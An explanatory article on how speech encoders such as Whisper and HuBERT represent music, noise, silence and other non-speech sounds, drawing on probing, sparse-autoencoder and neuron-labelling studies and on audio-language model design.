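# Features for music, noise, silence and other non-speech sounds in speech encoders

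## What is a speech encoder, and how are features found in it?

A speech encoder is the part of a speech model that turns audio into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that the rest of the model works from. Most speech encoders exist to support transcription, but the recordings they process also contain non-speech sounds such as music, traffic, a barking dog, laughter, coughs, breathing, microphone hiss and silence. Since 2023, researchers who look inside these networks have found units that respond to laughter, to sirens and to the silence before somebody speaks. This is surprising because transcripts omit most of these sounds, so one might expect an encoder trained for transcription to discard them.

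Most of that research is on two encoders. One is the encoder in Whisper, a family of speech recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022. The other is HuBERT, which Facebook's AI laboratory developed in 2021. The two were trained on quite different tasks, and this affects which non-speech sounds they are likely to have features for.

### From sound to text in Whisper

Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), takes in exactly 30 seconds of audio at a time. The software resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements a second and converts it into a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency in which each cell holds the strength, on a logarithmic scale, of one frequency band at one moment. The original models use 80 bands, spaced roughly the way human hearing spaces pitch. A new column begins every 10 milliseconds,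 so 30 seconds of sound becomes a grid of 80 by 3,000. Two small convolution layers then blend neighbouring columns. The second moves in steps of two, which halves the length and leaves 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. Each of these time steps is called a frame.

The vectors then pass through the encoder's layers. Whisper tiny has 4 layers and 384 numbers per vector, Whisper small has 12 layers and 768 numbers, and Whisper large has 32 layers and 1,280 numbers. The last layer still outputs 1,500 vectors. A second network, the decoder, takes these vectors as input and produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has as many layers as the encoder. Each token depends on the audio and the text so far.

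Frames roughly keep their positions in time through all the encoder's layers. Ellena Reid showed this in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), an early study of Whisper tiny, by replacing the first 50 vectors of the encoder's output, which cover one second of audio, with vectors from an empty input. The first two words disappeared from the transcript and the rest stayed the same. It therefore makes sense to say that a unit responds at a particular moment in a recording.

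A recording shorter than 30 seconds is padded to that length. *Analysis of Whisper Tiny using sparse autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a 14.53-second clip that produces a grid of 80 by 3,000, in which more than half of the frames contain filler. The documentation of Bumblebee, a software library that runs Whisper, specifies that the filler should correspond to silence. A five-second dog bark processed in the standard way is therefore followed by 25 seconds of artificial silence.

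Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and the transcripts that came with it. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review of the field, classes this as weak supervision because nobody guarantees that such transcripts are accurate. Training adjusts the network to make the given transcript more probable. Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) point out in *Whisper-AT* that nobody supplied labels for sound events such as "siren" or "applause". Some information about sounds may still have reached the training text haphazardly, because web captions sometimes contain a musical note or a remark in brackets. Whisper's published code includes a list of such symbols for the decoder to avoid.

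Radford and colleagues kept some segments without speech in Whisper's training data and trained the decoder to output a special "no speech" token for them, in the position where it would otherwise output the language. When the model runs, the probability it assigns to this token, the no-speech probability, serves as a speech detector. The detector is coarse because it gives a single value for the whole 30-second window and uses the same token for music, machine noise and silence. Radford and colleagues found that this probability alone was not enough to identify a segment without speech. They got more reliable results by combining a threshold of 0.6 with a second test, on how probable the decoder's words were on average. Even so, Whisper sometimes outputs words for audio that contains no speech, an error that researchers call hallucination.

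### HuBERT and training without transcripts

HuBERT has no decoder, and its initial training involves no text at all. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, took the labels from the audio itself. They described each moment of a recording by 39 numbers that capture the shape of its spectrum, and let k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sort these descriptions into 100 groups. Then they hid stretches of the input, ten 20-millisecond frames at a time, and trained the network to predict from the surrounding sound which group each hidden frame belonged to. In symbols, training raises the sum

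Σ log p(z_t | X̃, t)

over all hidden frames t, where z_t is the group label of frame t and X̃ is the recording with the holes in it. After the first round they clustered the output of the network's own sixth layer, this time into 500 groups, and trained again on the new labels. The base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per frame, the same as Whisper small, which makes the two convenient to compare.

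Under this scheme, a breath or a pause gets a group label just as a vowel does, and training penalises a wrong guess equally for each. Hsu and colleagues' introduction lists laughter, coughing, lip-smacking and vehicle engines among the things that a complete understanding of a recording has to model. But the base version learned from the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks read by volunteers, in which engines are presumably rare. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), a large study of both encoders, gives 60,000 hours for HuBERT, but that figure applies to the bigger versions, not the base version it analysed. HuBERT's training therefore rewarded modelling every sound, though the recordings contained few kinds. Whisper's training data contained a great many kinds of sound, but its training rewarded little except getting the words right.

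### Neurons, the residual stream and superposition

Within a layer, each frame's vector h goes through two additions. Leaving out some rescaling, they are

h ← h + attention(h)

h ← h + W₂ · GELU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Attention brings in information from other frames. The second line is the feed-forward part, often called the MLP. It expands the vector into a list four times as long, applies a function called GELU, and shrinks the list back to the original length. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neurons are the numbers in the longer list after GELU. Whisper tiny has 1,536 neurons per layer, and Whisper small has 3,072. The residual stream is the running vector h, to which every layer adds its output.

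Sadov, in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, explains why neurons and the residual stream call for different methods. GELU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages meaningful patterns to line up with single neurons during training. This doesn't apply to the residual stream, because if one rotated the whole vector and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason for any single coordinate to mean anything, although the usual training algorithms sometimes leave a preference for certain coordinates.

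Individual neurons can also be hard to interpret. When Reid played only the clips that most strongly activated a certain neuron in Whisper tiny, it seemed to respond to a single speech sound. Clips from across the neuron's whole range of activation included "sh", "ch" and "j". Sadov repeated the test and found this weaker evidence against a single meaning, since the sounds are similar and a weaker activation might only mean a less certain "j". The same neuron also took negative values. Isolated negative values tended to occur with "s", but others came just before and just after a strong positive activation. Sadov considered this pattern stronger evidence that the neuron's value doesn't simply measure how present one sound is. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and Reid's example is a mild case.

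The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If a layer gives each sound its own direction, and only a few of those sounds occur in any one frame, the directions interfere only a little. But each coordinate then contributes to many directions, which makes it hard to interpret on its own.

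### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector x from one layer of the speech encoder and computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line turns x into a much longer list f(x), and the second rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original from that list. Training makes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while holding most entries of f(x) at zero. Each column of W_dec is one entry in a learned dictionary of directions, and x̂ is a weighted sum of the few entries in use. One such entry, together with its activation on each frame, is a feature. (The model's own units keep the name neurons.)

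The SAEs that Aparin and colleagues trained on Whisper small and HuBERT base turn 768 dimensions into 6,144 features, of which an average of about 50, or 0.8 per cent, are active in each frame. Their function σ, BatchTopK, keeps the largest 50 × n values across a batch of n frames, so a complex frame can use more features than a simple one. Over a full window, about 75,000 of the 9.2 million values are non-zero. Older designs instead penalise the sum of the activations, the L1 norm, and don't directly set the number of active features.

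The rebuilt vector is never exact, but it can be close enough to use. When Aparin and colleagues replaced the real vector with the rebuilt one at the last layer of Whisper's encoder, the word error rate (the share of words transcribed wrongly) on clean LibriSpeech recordings rose from 5.1 to 5.2 per cent.

The features an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary and the audio used to train it. One of Sadov's SAEs for Whisper tiny had only 200 entries, fewer than the 384 dimensions of the activations it was decomposing, and its features tended to group similar speech sounds together. An SAE trained only on audiobooks would be unlikely to learn a feature for sirens. For this reason, Aparin and colleagues sensibly weighted their training data heavily towards non-speech datasets, but the number of non-speech features in their dictionary partly reflects that choice.

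### How a feature gets its name

Training produces features that are numbered but not labelled, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to, and the basic method is to listen. Reid ran 10,000 two-second clips through Whisper tiny, picked out the clips that activated a given neuron most, turned up the volume around the moment of peak activation, and noted what the clips had in common. For ten of the first 50 neurons in the third layer, Reid found no common sound. Reid could not find any units with a recognisable sound in the first two layers, and guessed in a reply on LessWrong that these units respond to frequency patterns that people do not hear as distinct kinds of sound.

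One weakness of listening is that the name can only come from what is in the clips. If no clip contains a kettle, no neuron will be identified as a kettle neuron. Reid acknowledged this bias. The top few clips also don't show which sounds activate the unit at half strength, where the "sh" and "ch" appeared.

Aparin and colleagues added methods that need less human listening. With a labelled collection, a program can search all 6,144 features for one that separates the clips marked "laughter" from the rest when its activation is compared with a threshold. They scored the separation by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed clips and false alarms. They also averaged the spectrograms around a feature's active frames to see what shape remained. Finally, they passed the active frames to an audio-captioning model and used a language model to condense its descriptions into one.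 Captioning can describe sounds that have no label in the collection, but it works poorly on speech. For a feature that responds to the syllable "ba", it produced "a man is speaking".

### Linear probes and interventions

A linear probe starts from labelled sounds rather than individual units, and tests how well one layer's activations distinguish them. The researcher freezes the speech encoder, runs the labelled clips through it, and trains a simple classifier on that layer's activations. Typically the probe averages each clip's frame vectors into one vector h̄, computes W h̄ + b, and picks the class with the highest score. Gong and colleagues did this for each of the 32 layers of Whisper large with 50 classes of everyday sounds, where random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time.

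High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information. It does not show that any one neuron or feature represents the sound, because W may draw on hundreds of dimensions. Nor does it show that the decoder uses the information. Gong and colleagues found sounds that a probe on Whisper recognised well but that still badly damaged Whisper's transcripts. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a weighted sum misses.

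To find out whether the model uses a feature, which a probe cannot show, researchers have to change the feature's activation while the model runs and see what happens to the output. This is called steering. Sadov found a feature in Whisper tiny that responded to "th" and lowered its activation, and "th" disappeared from several places in the transcript.

### The sound collections

Research on non-speech features uses a few public datasets. The figures below for ESC-50 and AudioSet come from Gong and colleagues, and the hours for FSD50K, MUSAN and WHAM! come from Aparin and colleagues.

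| Collection | Contents |
|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 2,000 five-second recordings of everyday sounds in 50 classes |
| AudioSet | Over 2 million ten-second clips from YouTube, with 527 possible labels |
| FSD50K | 108 hours of sound events with labels assigned by people |
| MUSAN | 112 hours of music, speech and noise |
| WHAM! | 58 hours of background noise, made for research on separating overlapping voices |
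| UrbanSound8K | 8,732 clips of up to four seconds in ten classes of city sound, such as drilling, car horns and sirens |

MUSAN contains speech, so a purely non-speech test has to exclude that part. ESC-50 and AudioSet label whole clips, whereas neurons and features respond frame by frame. A clip labeled "dog" may contain one bark and four seconds of quiet background sound, so a feature that tracks the bark perfectly will be inactive for most of the clip.

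## Does a speech encoder keep or discard background sound?

A sentence has the same transcript whether the speaker is in a studio or next to a boiling kettle. For years, the usual design goal for speech recognisers was therefore an encoder that turns both recordings into nearly the same vectors, so that the rest of the model doesn't have to handle background noise. Researchers call such a representation noise-invariant. Gong and colleagues, whose work on Whisper called this goal into question, cite five papers from 2009 to 2022 that pursued it explicitly.

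Some evidence also suggested that recognisers became noise-invariant without explicit pressure. In *What does a network layer hear?* (2019), researchers trained a second network to turn a recogniser's hidden layers back into sound. When the recogniser had learned from speech with added noise, the second network could not reproduce the noise from the first recurrent layer, even though its target was the noisy recording. The recogniser had apparently removed the noise by that layer. The researchers suspected that the first few layers served to remove noise.

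Gong and colleagues found that Whisper, which copes with noise unusually well, does not do so by discarding background sound. This is evidence against the idea that robustness usually comes about that way.

### Probing every layer for background sound

They first confirmed the robustness by mixing ESC-50 sounds into clean LibriSpeech recordings at increasing loudness and measuring the word error rate of several recognisers. Whisper's error rate rose the least. The other recognisers included versions of HuBERT and of wav2vec 2.0, another speech encoder initially trained without transcripts.

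Next they ran linear probes on every layer of each encoder, using ESC-50 clips with no speech mixed in. A noise-invariant encoder should do badly on this test. Whisper, the recogniser least disturbed by background sounds, had the highest accuracy, and its deepest layers kept the information too. A probe on the last of its 32 layers classified the sound correctly 87.0 per cent of the time. In the other recognisers, accuracy fell with depth, as one would expect if later layers specialise in speech and discard other sounds.

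The same relation held within the Whisper family. Larger models transcribed noisy speech better and, with a small classifier added, also labelled sounds better, although small, medium and large differed little in labelling. Whisper base, with 74 million parameters, beat a 964-million-parameter version of HuBERT at both tasks. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training data, because the public HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models learned from clean speech such as audiobooks, while Whisper learned from audio on the web. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training task and in how much transcribed speech they learned from, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

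The researchers then computed two numbers for each of the 50 sound classes. The first was the F1 score of the last-layer probe, which measures how recognisable the sound is from Whisper's activations. The second was the rise in Whisper's word error rate when they turned the sound up from 20 decibels below the speech (a hundredth of its power) to 10 decibels above it (ten times its power). Sounds that the probe recognised well tended to raise the error rate less.

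Sounds that the probe recognised poorly nearly always did a lot of damage to speech recognition, but so did some that it recognised well. Gong and colleagues explained that some noises cover the same frequencies as speech so thoroughly that no recogniser could transcribe the speech well. They concluded that being able to recognise a sound is necessary but not sufficient for being robust to it.

### Is recognition "conditioned" on the noise?

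Gong and colleagues hypothesised from these results that Whisper first encodes the background sound and then recognises the speech conditioned on the type of noise. If so, the same high-frequency sound could be treated as an "s" in a quiet room and as part of the background next to a running tap. In an older technique called noise-aware training, engineers supplied information about the noise as an extra input, whereas Whisper would have learned to produce that information itself.

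The evidence that Whisper uses a background sound's identity to work out the words is a correlation, and a nearly empty corner of a scatter plot with 50 points is weak support for calling recognition of the sound "necessary". Recognisability and robustness could easily have a common cause. For example, a high, narrowband whistle is easy to tell from other sounds and leaves most of the speech spectrum untouched, so it would score well on both measures even if Whisper made no use of its identity.

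The probe also received only sounds without speech. An encoder could represent a siren heard alone but lose it once somebody talks, leaving no information about the siren to condition on. Later work makes this unlikely. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Whisper large-v3 to separate LibriSpeech's "clean" recordings from its "other" recordings, which they treated as noisy. Accuracy reached 90.0 per cent at layer 27, but the labels are only a rough stand-in for noise. LibriSpeech's compilers sorted speakers by how many errors an earlier recogniser made on their speech, so accent and delivery may account for part of that accuracy.

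*Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It describes a trained module between Whisper's encoder and decoder that rounds the encoder's output to a limited set of codes and treats the rounding error as noise. These errors clustered by type of noise for noisy speech but not for clean speech. So the encoder's output contains information about the type of noise even while somebody is speaking, at least for the noise types in the module's training data.

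How much does a background sound change the encoder's output? Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, measured this for eight encoders, two of them Whisper models. They averaged the last layer's vectors over a recording, added a sound to the recording, averaged again, and took the cosine distance between the two averages:

d(e, e′) = 1 − (e · e′) / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖)

Whisper's average is far from invariant to sound added in the pauses in speech. The scale for comparison was the distance between two takes of one actor speaking the same sentence in the same manner. Continuous noise or a chord moved the average as far as a second take did once the added sound reached a level 4 to 18 decibels below the recording's own background. Five encoders trained without transcripts were more sensitive, and shifted as far as they did for a second take when the added sound was 24 to 34 decibels below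 the background.

Whisper also looks fairly stable compared with networks built for general audio. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) reports that Whisper's embeddings have a normalised sensitivity of 0.23 to noise and 0.14 to reverberation, against 0.46 and 0.44 for VGGish, a sound-classification network. Training on transcripts seems to have reduced Whisper's response to noise, though its representation is still "noise-variant", as Gong and colleagues call it.

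Kovalev and Manocha's other main result points to a rival explanation of Whisper's robustness. They placed the same sounds either over the words or in the pauses. At 20 decibels below the speech, sounds with few gaps raised the word error rate by 5.6 points when they overlapped the words and by 0.5 points when they fell in the pauses, even though the sounds in the pauses changed the encoder's output vectors more. A large change in the output can therefore have little effect on recognition. These figures are averages over seven encoders with recognisers trained on top of them, and the tests did not use Whisper's own decoder.

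The reason may be geometrical. Suppose a later part of the model computes a score w · e + b from the vector e. If noise changes e to e′, the score changes by w · (e′ − e), which is zero when e′ − e is at right angles to w. Kovalev and Manocha did not measure whether this happens in their encoders. If it does in Whisper, the encoder could carry a lot of information about a siren in directions that barely affect the decoder's choice of words. The decoder would then be robust because it is insensitive to those directions, without any conditioning.

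A probe should find the siren whether recognition is conditioned on the noise or the decoder ignores the directions that encode it. Erasing the siren's identity from the encoder's output while leaving the speech in place would help distinguish these explanations. The transcript should get worse in the first case and stay the same in the second. Gong and colleagues did not run this experiment. The closest evidence comes from the rounding module, whose codes differ less between clean and noisy versions of the same speech. A recogniser built on those codes made errors on only 1.87 per cent of words in clean speech. This doesn't settle the question, because the module may have used the noise information to correct the speech before discarding it.

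Gong and colleagues established that a recogniser can be robust to noise without being noise-invariant. They wrote that this doesn't show noise invariance to be unhelpful, and they still recommended aiming for it where training data is scarce. The conditioning hypothesis is best treated as open.

### How much detail does the encoder hold?

ESC-50 is an easy test because each clip has just one of 50 labels, and the classes are as different as a dog and a church bell. AudioSet is much harder, with over ten times as many labels and often several on one clip, and Whisper's results on it are different.

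The usual score there is mean average precision (mAP). For each label, one ranks all the test clips by how strongly the model assigns them that label. At each clip that truly has the label, one computes the precision, which is the share of clips down to that point that have the label. The label's average precision is the mean of these values. If only two clips contain a siren, and the model ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The mAP is the mean over all labels, here multiplied by 100. Random ranking would give each label an average precision close to the share of clips that have it, which is tiny for most AudioSet labels.

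Gong and colleagues froze Whisper large and attached increasingly capable classifiers to it. They trained each one separately on AudioSet's balanced set of about 20,000 clips and on the full set of about 2 million. The table also includes Whisper large with all its weights retrained, and AST, a dedicated sound tagger.

| What reads the audio | Trained parameters | ESC-50 accuracy (%) | AudioSet mAP, 20,000 clips | AudioSet mAP, 2 million clips |
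|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, averaged over time, then a linear layer | 0.7 million | 87.0 | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| Weighted average of all layers, then the same | 0.7 million | 90.2 | 25.7 | 32.4 |
| Weighted average of all layers, then a transformer over time | 20 million | 91.0 | 32.1 | 41.0 |
| Small transformer over time and layers | 7 million | 91.7 | 32.8 | 41.5 |
| Whisper large, fully retrained | 655 million | 90.0 | 34.7 | 45.7 |
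| AST, fully trained | 87 million | 88.8 | 34.7 | 45.9 |

In the first row, the score from the last layer did not improve with a hundred times as many labelled clips. Apparently 20,000 clips were enough for a linear layer to learn all it could from the time-averaged output of the last layer. The weighted average of all layers gained almost 7 points from the extra data. Its classifier is the same size except for one learned weight per layer, so the 12-point gap between the two on the full set must come from the earlier layers. These hold detail about sounds that the last layer has either lost or turned into a form that a linear layer can't use. Gong and colleagues did not test a transformer on the last layer alone, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

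No single layer is best for all sounds either. The layers that best identified each ESC-50 sound were spread over the encoder, so the researchers built a classifier that could attend to different layers for different sounds. Attention over layers helped only a little, raising the score on the full set from 41.0 to 42.1 at equal width. Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from the transformer that processes the sequence in time. The simpler methods average a whole clip into one vector, which is nearly the same whatever order the sounds come in.

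The score of 41.5 reflects both Whisper and the added network. The network learned from 2 million labelled examples, so it did more than read out finished categories, but it could not create information that Whisper's layers lacked. When Gong and colleagues tested the 40-million-parameter version on the 20,000-clip set, it scored 33.0 with Whisper and 20.2 with the large HuBERT model. The network's size was not decisive either, since a version with only 0.6 million parameters, fewer than the linear classifier has, scored 30.0 with Whisper. Whisper's layers hold plenty of information about sounds, but using it takes some processing across time.

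Another way to test how much a trained classifier contributes is to score an encoder with and without one. *X-ARES* (2025), a benchmark that spans speech, sound and music, does this for each encoder. The score without a trained classifier uses nearest neighbours, which gives a recording the label of the training recordings whose vectors are closest. Whisper base averaged 0.646 with the trained classifier, second among 13 encoders, but only 0.301 with nearest neighbours, which placed it ninth. Recordings of the same kind therefore need not be close together in Whisper's vector space, even when a classifier can learn to group them. The averages include speech tasks, so they don't measure background sound alone.

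The remaining gap to AST is about 4 points on the full AudioSet, and retraining all of Whisper closes it. The architecture can evidently tag sounds as well as AST does, but training on transcripts alone leaves it somewhat less accurate.

### What audio-language models take from Whisper

These gaps now matter in practice because audio-language models often use Whisper's encoder. An audio-language model is a large language model that accepts sound as well as text. An encoder turns the audio into vectors, a small adapter converts them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. Xiaomi's *MiDashengLM* (2025) calls Whisper one of the most common choices of encoder and lists eight audio-language models that use it, including Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. Users ask these models about music and traffic as well as speech, but the language model can't use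 information that the encoder discards.

An early example was LTU-AS, described in *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and built directly on the Whisper-AT results. It keeps Whisper frozen and passes the decoder's transcript to the language model as ordinary text. Separately, the transformer over time and layers, already trained on AudioSet, condenses the outputs of all 32 encoder layers into 25 vectors for ten seconds of audio. The researchers used every layer because different layers hold different kinds of information.

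They then removed each input in turn. Without the transcript, LTU-AS correctly identified 81.9 per cent of ESC-50 sounds, slightly more than the 80.8 per cent with both inputs, but its word error rate was 97.2 per cent. With only the transcript, its accuracy on ESC-50 fell to 7.7 per cent. So nearly all of the model's information about non-speech sounds came from the encoder's layers, through a network trained on sound labels. An earlier model, LTU, used AST as its encoder and was trained only on non-speech questions. It scored slightly higher on ESC-50, at 82.8 per cent, but could not transcribe speech.

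Many later models used only the encoder's last layer, the weakest source of sound information in the Whisper-AT table. In *Whisper-AuT*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce reported that their captioning model xVox had needed about 184 million training samples. They blamed this partly on an encoder that represented music and environmental sound poorly, which the language-model training had to make up for.

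To fix this, they first trained Whisper large-v3 further, encoder and decoder together, on about 20 million pairs of audio and text. Of these, 80 per cent were speech with transcripts, 10 per cent were environmental sound and 10 per cent were music, both with captions written by commercial models. Training on captions rewards the encoder for representing sounds such as a violin or a passing train, which training on transcripts rarely does. They then discarded the decoder. The training took about 23 hours on eight GPUs.

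Linear probes on the averaged last layer improved in all three areas:

| Test | Whisper large-v3 (%) | Whisper-AuT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, environmental sounds | 54.5 | 77.5 |
| GTZAN, ten genres of music | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| Speech Commands, spoken keywords | 87.6 | 88.3 |

The gain on ESC-50 is large, with no loss on the speech test. The gain on music is less certain because the GTZAN test set has only 200 clips, so 5 points is a difference of ten clips.

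Qiu and colleagues' starting figure of 54.5 per cent is puzzling, however, because Gong and colleagues had measured 87.0 per cent on ESC-50 for the last layer of Whisper large. Even after retraining, Qiu and colleagues' encoder scored below 87.0 per cent. The two groups used different versions of the model. They also divided the clips differently, with Gong and colleagues rotating through all five folds of ESC-50 and Qiu and colleagues testing on one, though that alone would hardly lower the score by 30 points.

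Padding may explain more of it. Gong and colleagues describe 10-second inputs. If Qiu and colleagues padded five-second clips to Whisper's standard 30 seconds and averaged over the whole window, five sixths of each average came from padding. This is a guess, since they don't describe how they treated the padding, but the original Whisper did much better on GTZAN, whose 30-second clips need none. The comparison between the two encoders is still fair, because both went through the same procedure. But 54.5 per cent is a poor measure of how much information about everyday sounds Whisper's encoder keeps. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether the better encoder shortens the training of a language model, and left that for later work.

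### A second encoder, or a new one

*SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines Whisper large-v2 with BEATs, an encoder that learns from general audio by predicting masked sound tokens. Both encoders produce 50 vectors a second, so SALMONN concatenates the two vectors for each moment. Tang and colleagues cited Whisper-AT for the point that Whisper's features include background noise, and added BEATs for what they called high-level non-speech semantics. They described the two encoders as complementary, which is reasonable given how each was trained. However, they reported no version of SALMONN without BEATs, so the design shows what they expected of Whisper but doesn't measure what it lacked.

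In the successor paper, *SALMONN-2*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a more useful comparison. They trained the same language model with several frozen encoders and scored its captions for AudioCaps, a set of everyday sound clips, by how close they came in meaning to human ones. Whisper and BEATs together scored 68.3. Used alone, the encoder from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that still relied on Whisper, scored 63.6, and AF-Whisper, a retrained Whisper, scored 67.2. AF-Whisper was far ahead of the pair on music captions but worse at recognising speech, with a word error rate of 12.5 per cent on GigaSpeech, a varied collection of recordings, against 9.6 for the pair. The paper did not test an unmodified Whisper alone, so the exact contribution of BEATs remains unknown. Still, retraining the first encoder seems to provide most of what a second one offers for everyday sounds.

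*Audio Flamingo 3* (2025) introduces AF-Whisper, a version of Whisper large-v3 trained further to caption audio. The approach resembles Whisper-AuT, except that a single caption can cover the speech, ambient sound and music in a recording. At least one later model, in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), uses the same encoder.

Training a new encoder from scratch takes more resources than starting from an existing one. Alibaba's Qwen team did this for Qwen3-Omni, replacing Whisper with an encoder called AuT trained on 20 million hours of audio. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), 80 per cent of the data was Chinese and English speech with machine-made transcripts, 10 per cent was speech in other languages, and 10 per cent was for audio understanding. The team wanted more general-purpose representations and an encoder that could process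 sound as it arrives, which Whisper's fixed 30-second window makes awkward. They changed several other parts of the model at the same time, so its benchmark results don't show how much the new encoder contributed. For the next version, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an AuT encoder again trained from scratch, on 40 million hours of audio.

*MiDashengLM* makes the most explicit case against training on transcripts. It points out that pipelines for producing transcribed speech discard music, environmental noise and silent pauses before training begins. It also argues that transcription is too easy a task, because the words come in the same order as the sounds, and a model can match them piece by piece without taking in the whole scene. It trains its own encoder on general captions instead. The Whisper-AT results count against a strong version of this argument, since Whisper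 learned a great deal about non-speech sounds from a task that didn't require it. They support a weaker version, that this learning is incomplete and hard to extract from the last layer.

Some developers have not found the shortfall serious enough to act on. *Competitive Audio-Language Models with Data-Efficient Single-Stage Training on Public Data* (2025) reports choosing Whisper over BEATs and several other general audio encoders for Falcon3-Audio, partly because of Whisper's strong record on non-speech audio. Explicit training on sounds is common among newer systems, however. *VocalGrad* (2026) notes that Step-Audio 2's encoder was trained on both speech recognition and audio event detection. The *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes an encoder that uses the Whisper large-v3 architecture but was trained from scratch. It was trained first on up to 13 million hours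 of unlabelled audio, then on transcription, and finally on transcription together with emotions, speaker attributes and sound events.

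## Which neurons and dictionary features respond to non-speech sounds?

Linear probes show that Whisper's layers contain plenty of information about background sounds, but they can't show whether any single unit responds to laughter or to a siren. Ellena Reid examined individual neurons in Whisper tiny in 2023, and Konstantine Sadov examined individual SAE features in several Whisper models in late 2024, both mostly by ear. Three of the 50 neurons in Reid's published table have non-speech labels, while Sadov found features for laughter, keyboards, sirens and several other sounds. Much of the difference probably comes from the audio each researcher played to the network.

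### Fifty neurons in Whisper tiny

Glazer and colleagues describe Reid's post, *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, as the first large-scale interpretability analysis of Whisper. The post's main table lists the labels Reid assigned by ear to the first 50 of the 1,536 neurons in the third of Whisper tiny's four layers.

| Reid's label | Neurons | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6, 12 | 2 |
| Microphone turning on | 38 | 1 |
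| No label | 11, 17, 25, 26, 27, 29, 30, 31, 41, 46 | 10 |
| Speech sounds, such as "m", "w" or "the" | All the others | 37 |

Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so the first 50 are about as good as a random sample. Three of them have non-speech labels, and at that rate the whole layer would have about 90. Because three is such a small count, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 250.

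The labels are also rough. In the forum version of the post, Reid calls neurons 6 and 12 "white noise", which strictly means noise with equal energy at all frequencies, like the hiss of an untuned radio. Listening to a few clips can't show whether the two neurons respond to any broadband noise or only to hiss, or how they differ.

Neuron 38 shows how a neuron's label can depend on the clips used. Reid labelled it "microphone turning on". Sadov repeated Reid's exercise on LibriSpeech audiobooks and found that the first 50 neurons generally followed Reid's table. But in the notes to *FREUD*, Sadov's published code, Sadov wrote, with a question mark, that neuron 38 appears to respond most strongly at the start of an exclamation. Both descriptions would fit a neuron that responds to a sudden rise in loudness after quiet. If neuron 38 does this, the labels differ because the two collections happened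 to contain different sudden sounds.

### Why spoken clips undercount non-speech neurons

Reid doesn't name the source of the clips, which total about five and a half hours of audio, but they were probably mostly speech. Reid also used them to study neurons in the decoder, and printed transcripts of the clips that most activated three of those neurons. All 29 transcripts contain words or numbers, such as "this salad" and "the 20th". This suggests that the clips were mostly speech but doesn't prove it, because decoder neurons that respond to words would be activated most by clips with words in them anyway.

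A speech-heavy collection leads to undercounting neurons that respond to non-speech sounds. Ranking clips by activation always produces a top ten, even if no clip contains the sound that activates the neuron most. If a neuron responds to sirens and no clip contains one, the top ten might be long vowels with rising pitch, and a listener would label it a vowel neuron. If the clips seemed to have nothing in common, the listener would leave the neuron unlabeled. Speech neurons are much less likely to be missed, since the collection will contain plenty of examples of a speech sound such as "m".

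The non-speech labels in Reid's table fit this explanation, since background noise and the sound of a microphone are to be expected in recordings of people talking. Some of the ten unlabelled neurons may respond to sounds that were missing from the clips, but they may equally respond to several unrelated things, or to frequency patterns that people don't hear as a distinct sound. Reid suggested using optimisation to generate the sound that most activates a neuron, which would not depend on having the right clip, but left this to future work.

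Reid also trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Whisper tiny. The six example features all respond to speech sounds, including "r", "n" and "p". These were illustrations rather than a sample, so they don't show how common non-speech features were.

A reader on LessWrong asked Reid what happens when the model is given nature sounds, music or laughter. Reid replied that it outputs either nothing or unrelated text. This describes the decoder's output, from which we can infer little about the encoder. A neuron could respond strongly to every laugh in a recording even if the transcript stayed blank. In another reply, Reid said that simple probes on the last two layers suggested these layers had learned to distinguish speech from non-speech, but gave no accuracy figures.

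### Listening at lower activation levels

Reid's top clips made some neurons look more specific than they were. Neuron 3 seemed to respond only to a hard "c" until Reid listened to clips that activated it at other levels and also heard "g". The two consonants are made with the tongue in the same place and differ mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate. Neuron 1 likewise responded to similar sounds, "sh", "ch" and "j", which all contain a burst of high-pitched friction.

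Reid published these examples only for speech neurons, but the same test would be useful for neurons 6 and 12. The consonants "s", "f" and "sh" are a kind of noise, produced by forcing air through a narrow gap, so a neuron labelled "noise" might respond at half strength to "s", and a neuron labelled "s" might respond to a hissing kettle. Whether a neuron is classed as speech or non-speech could then depend on which clips the researcher played.

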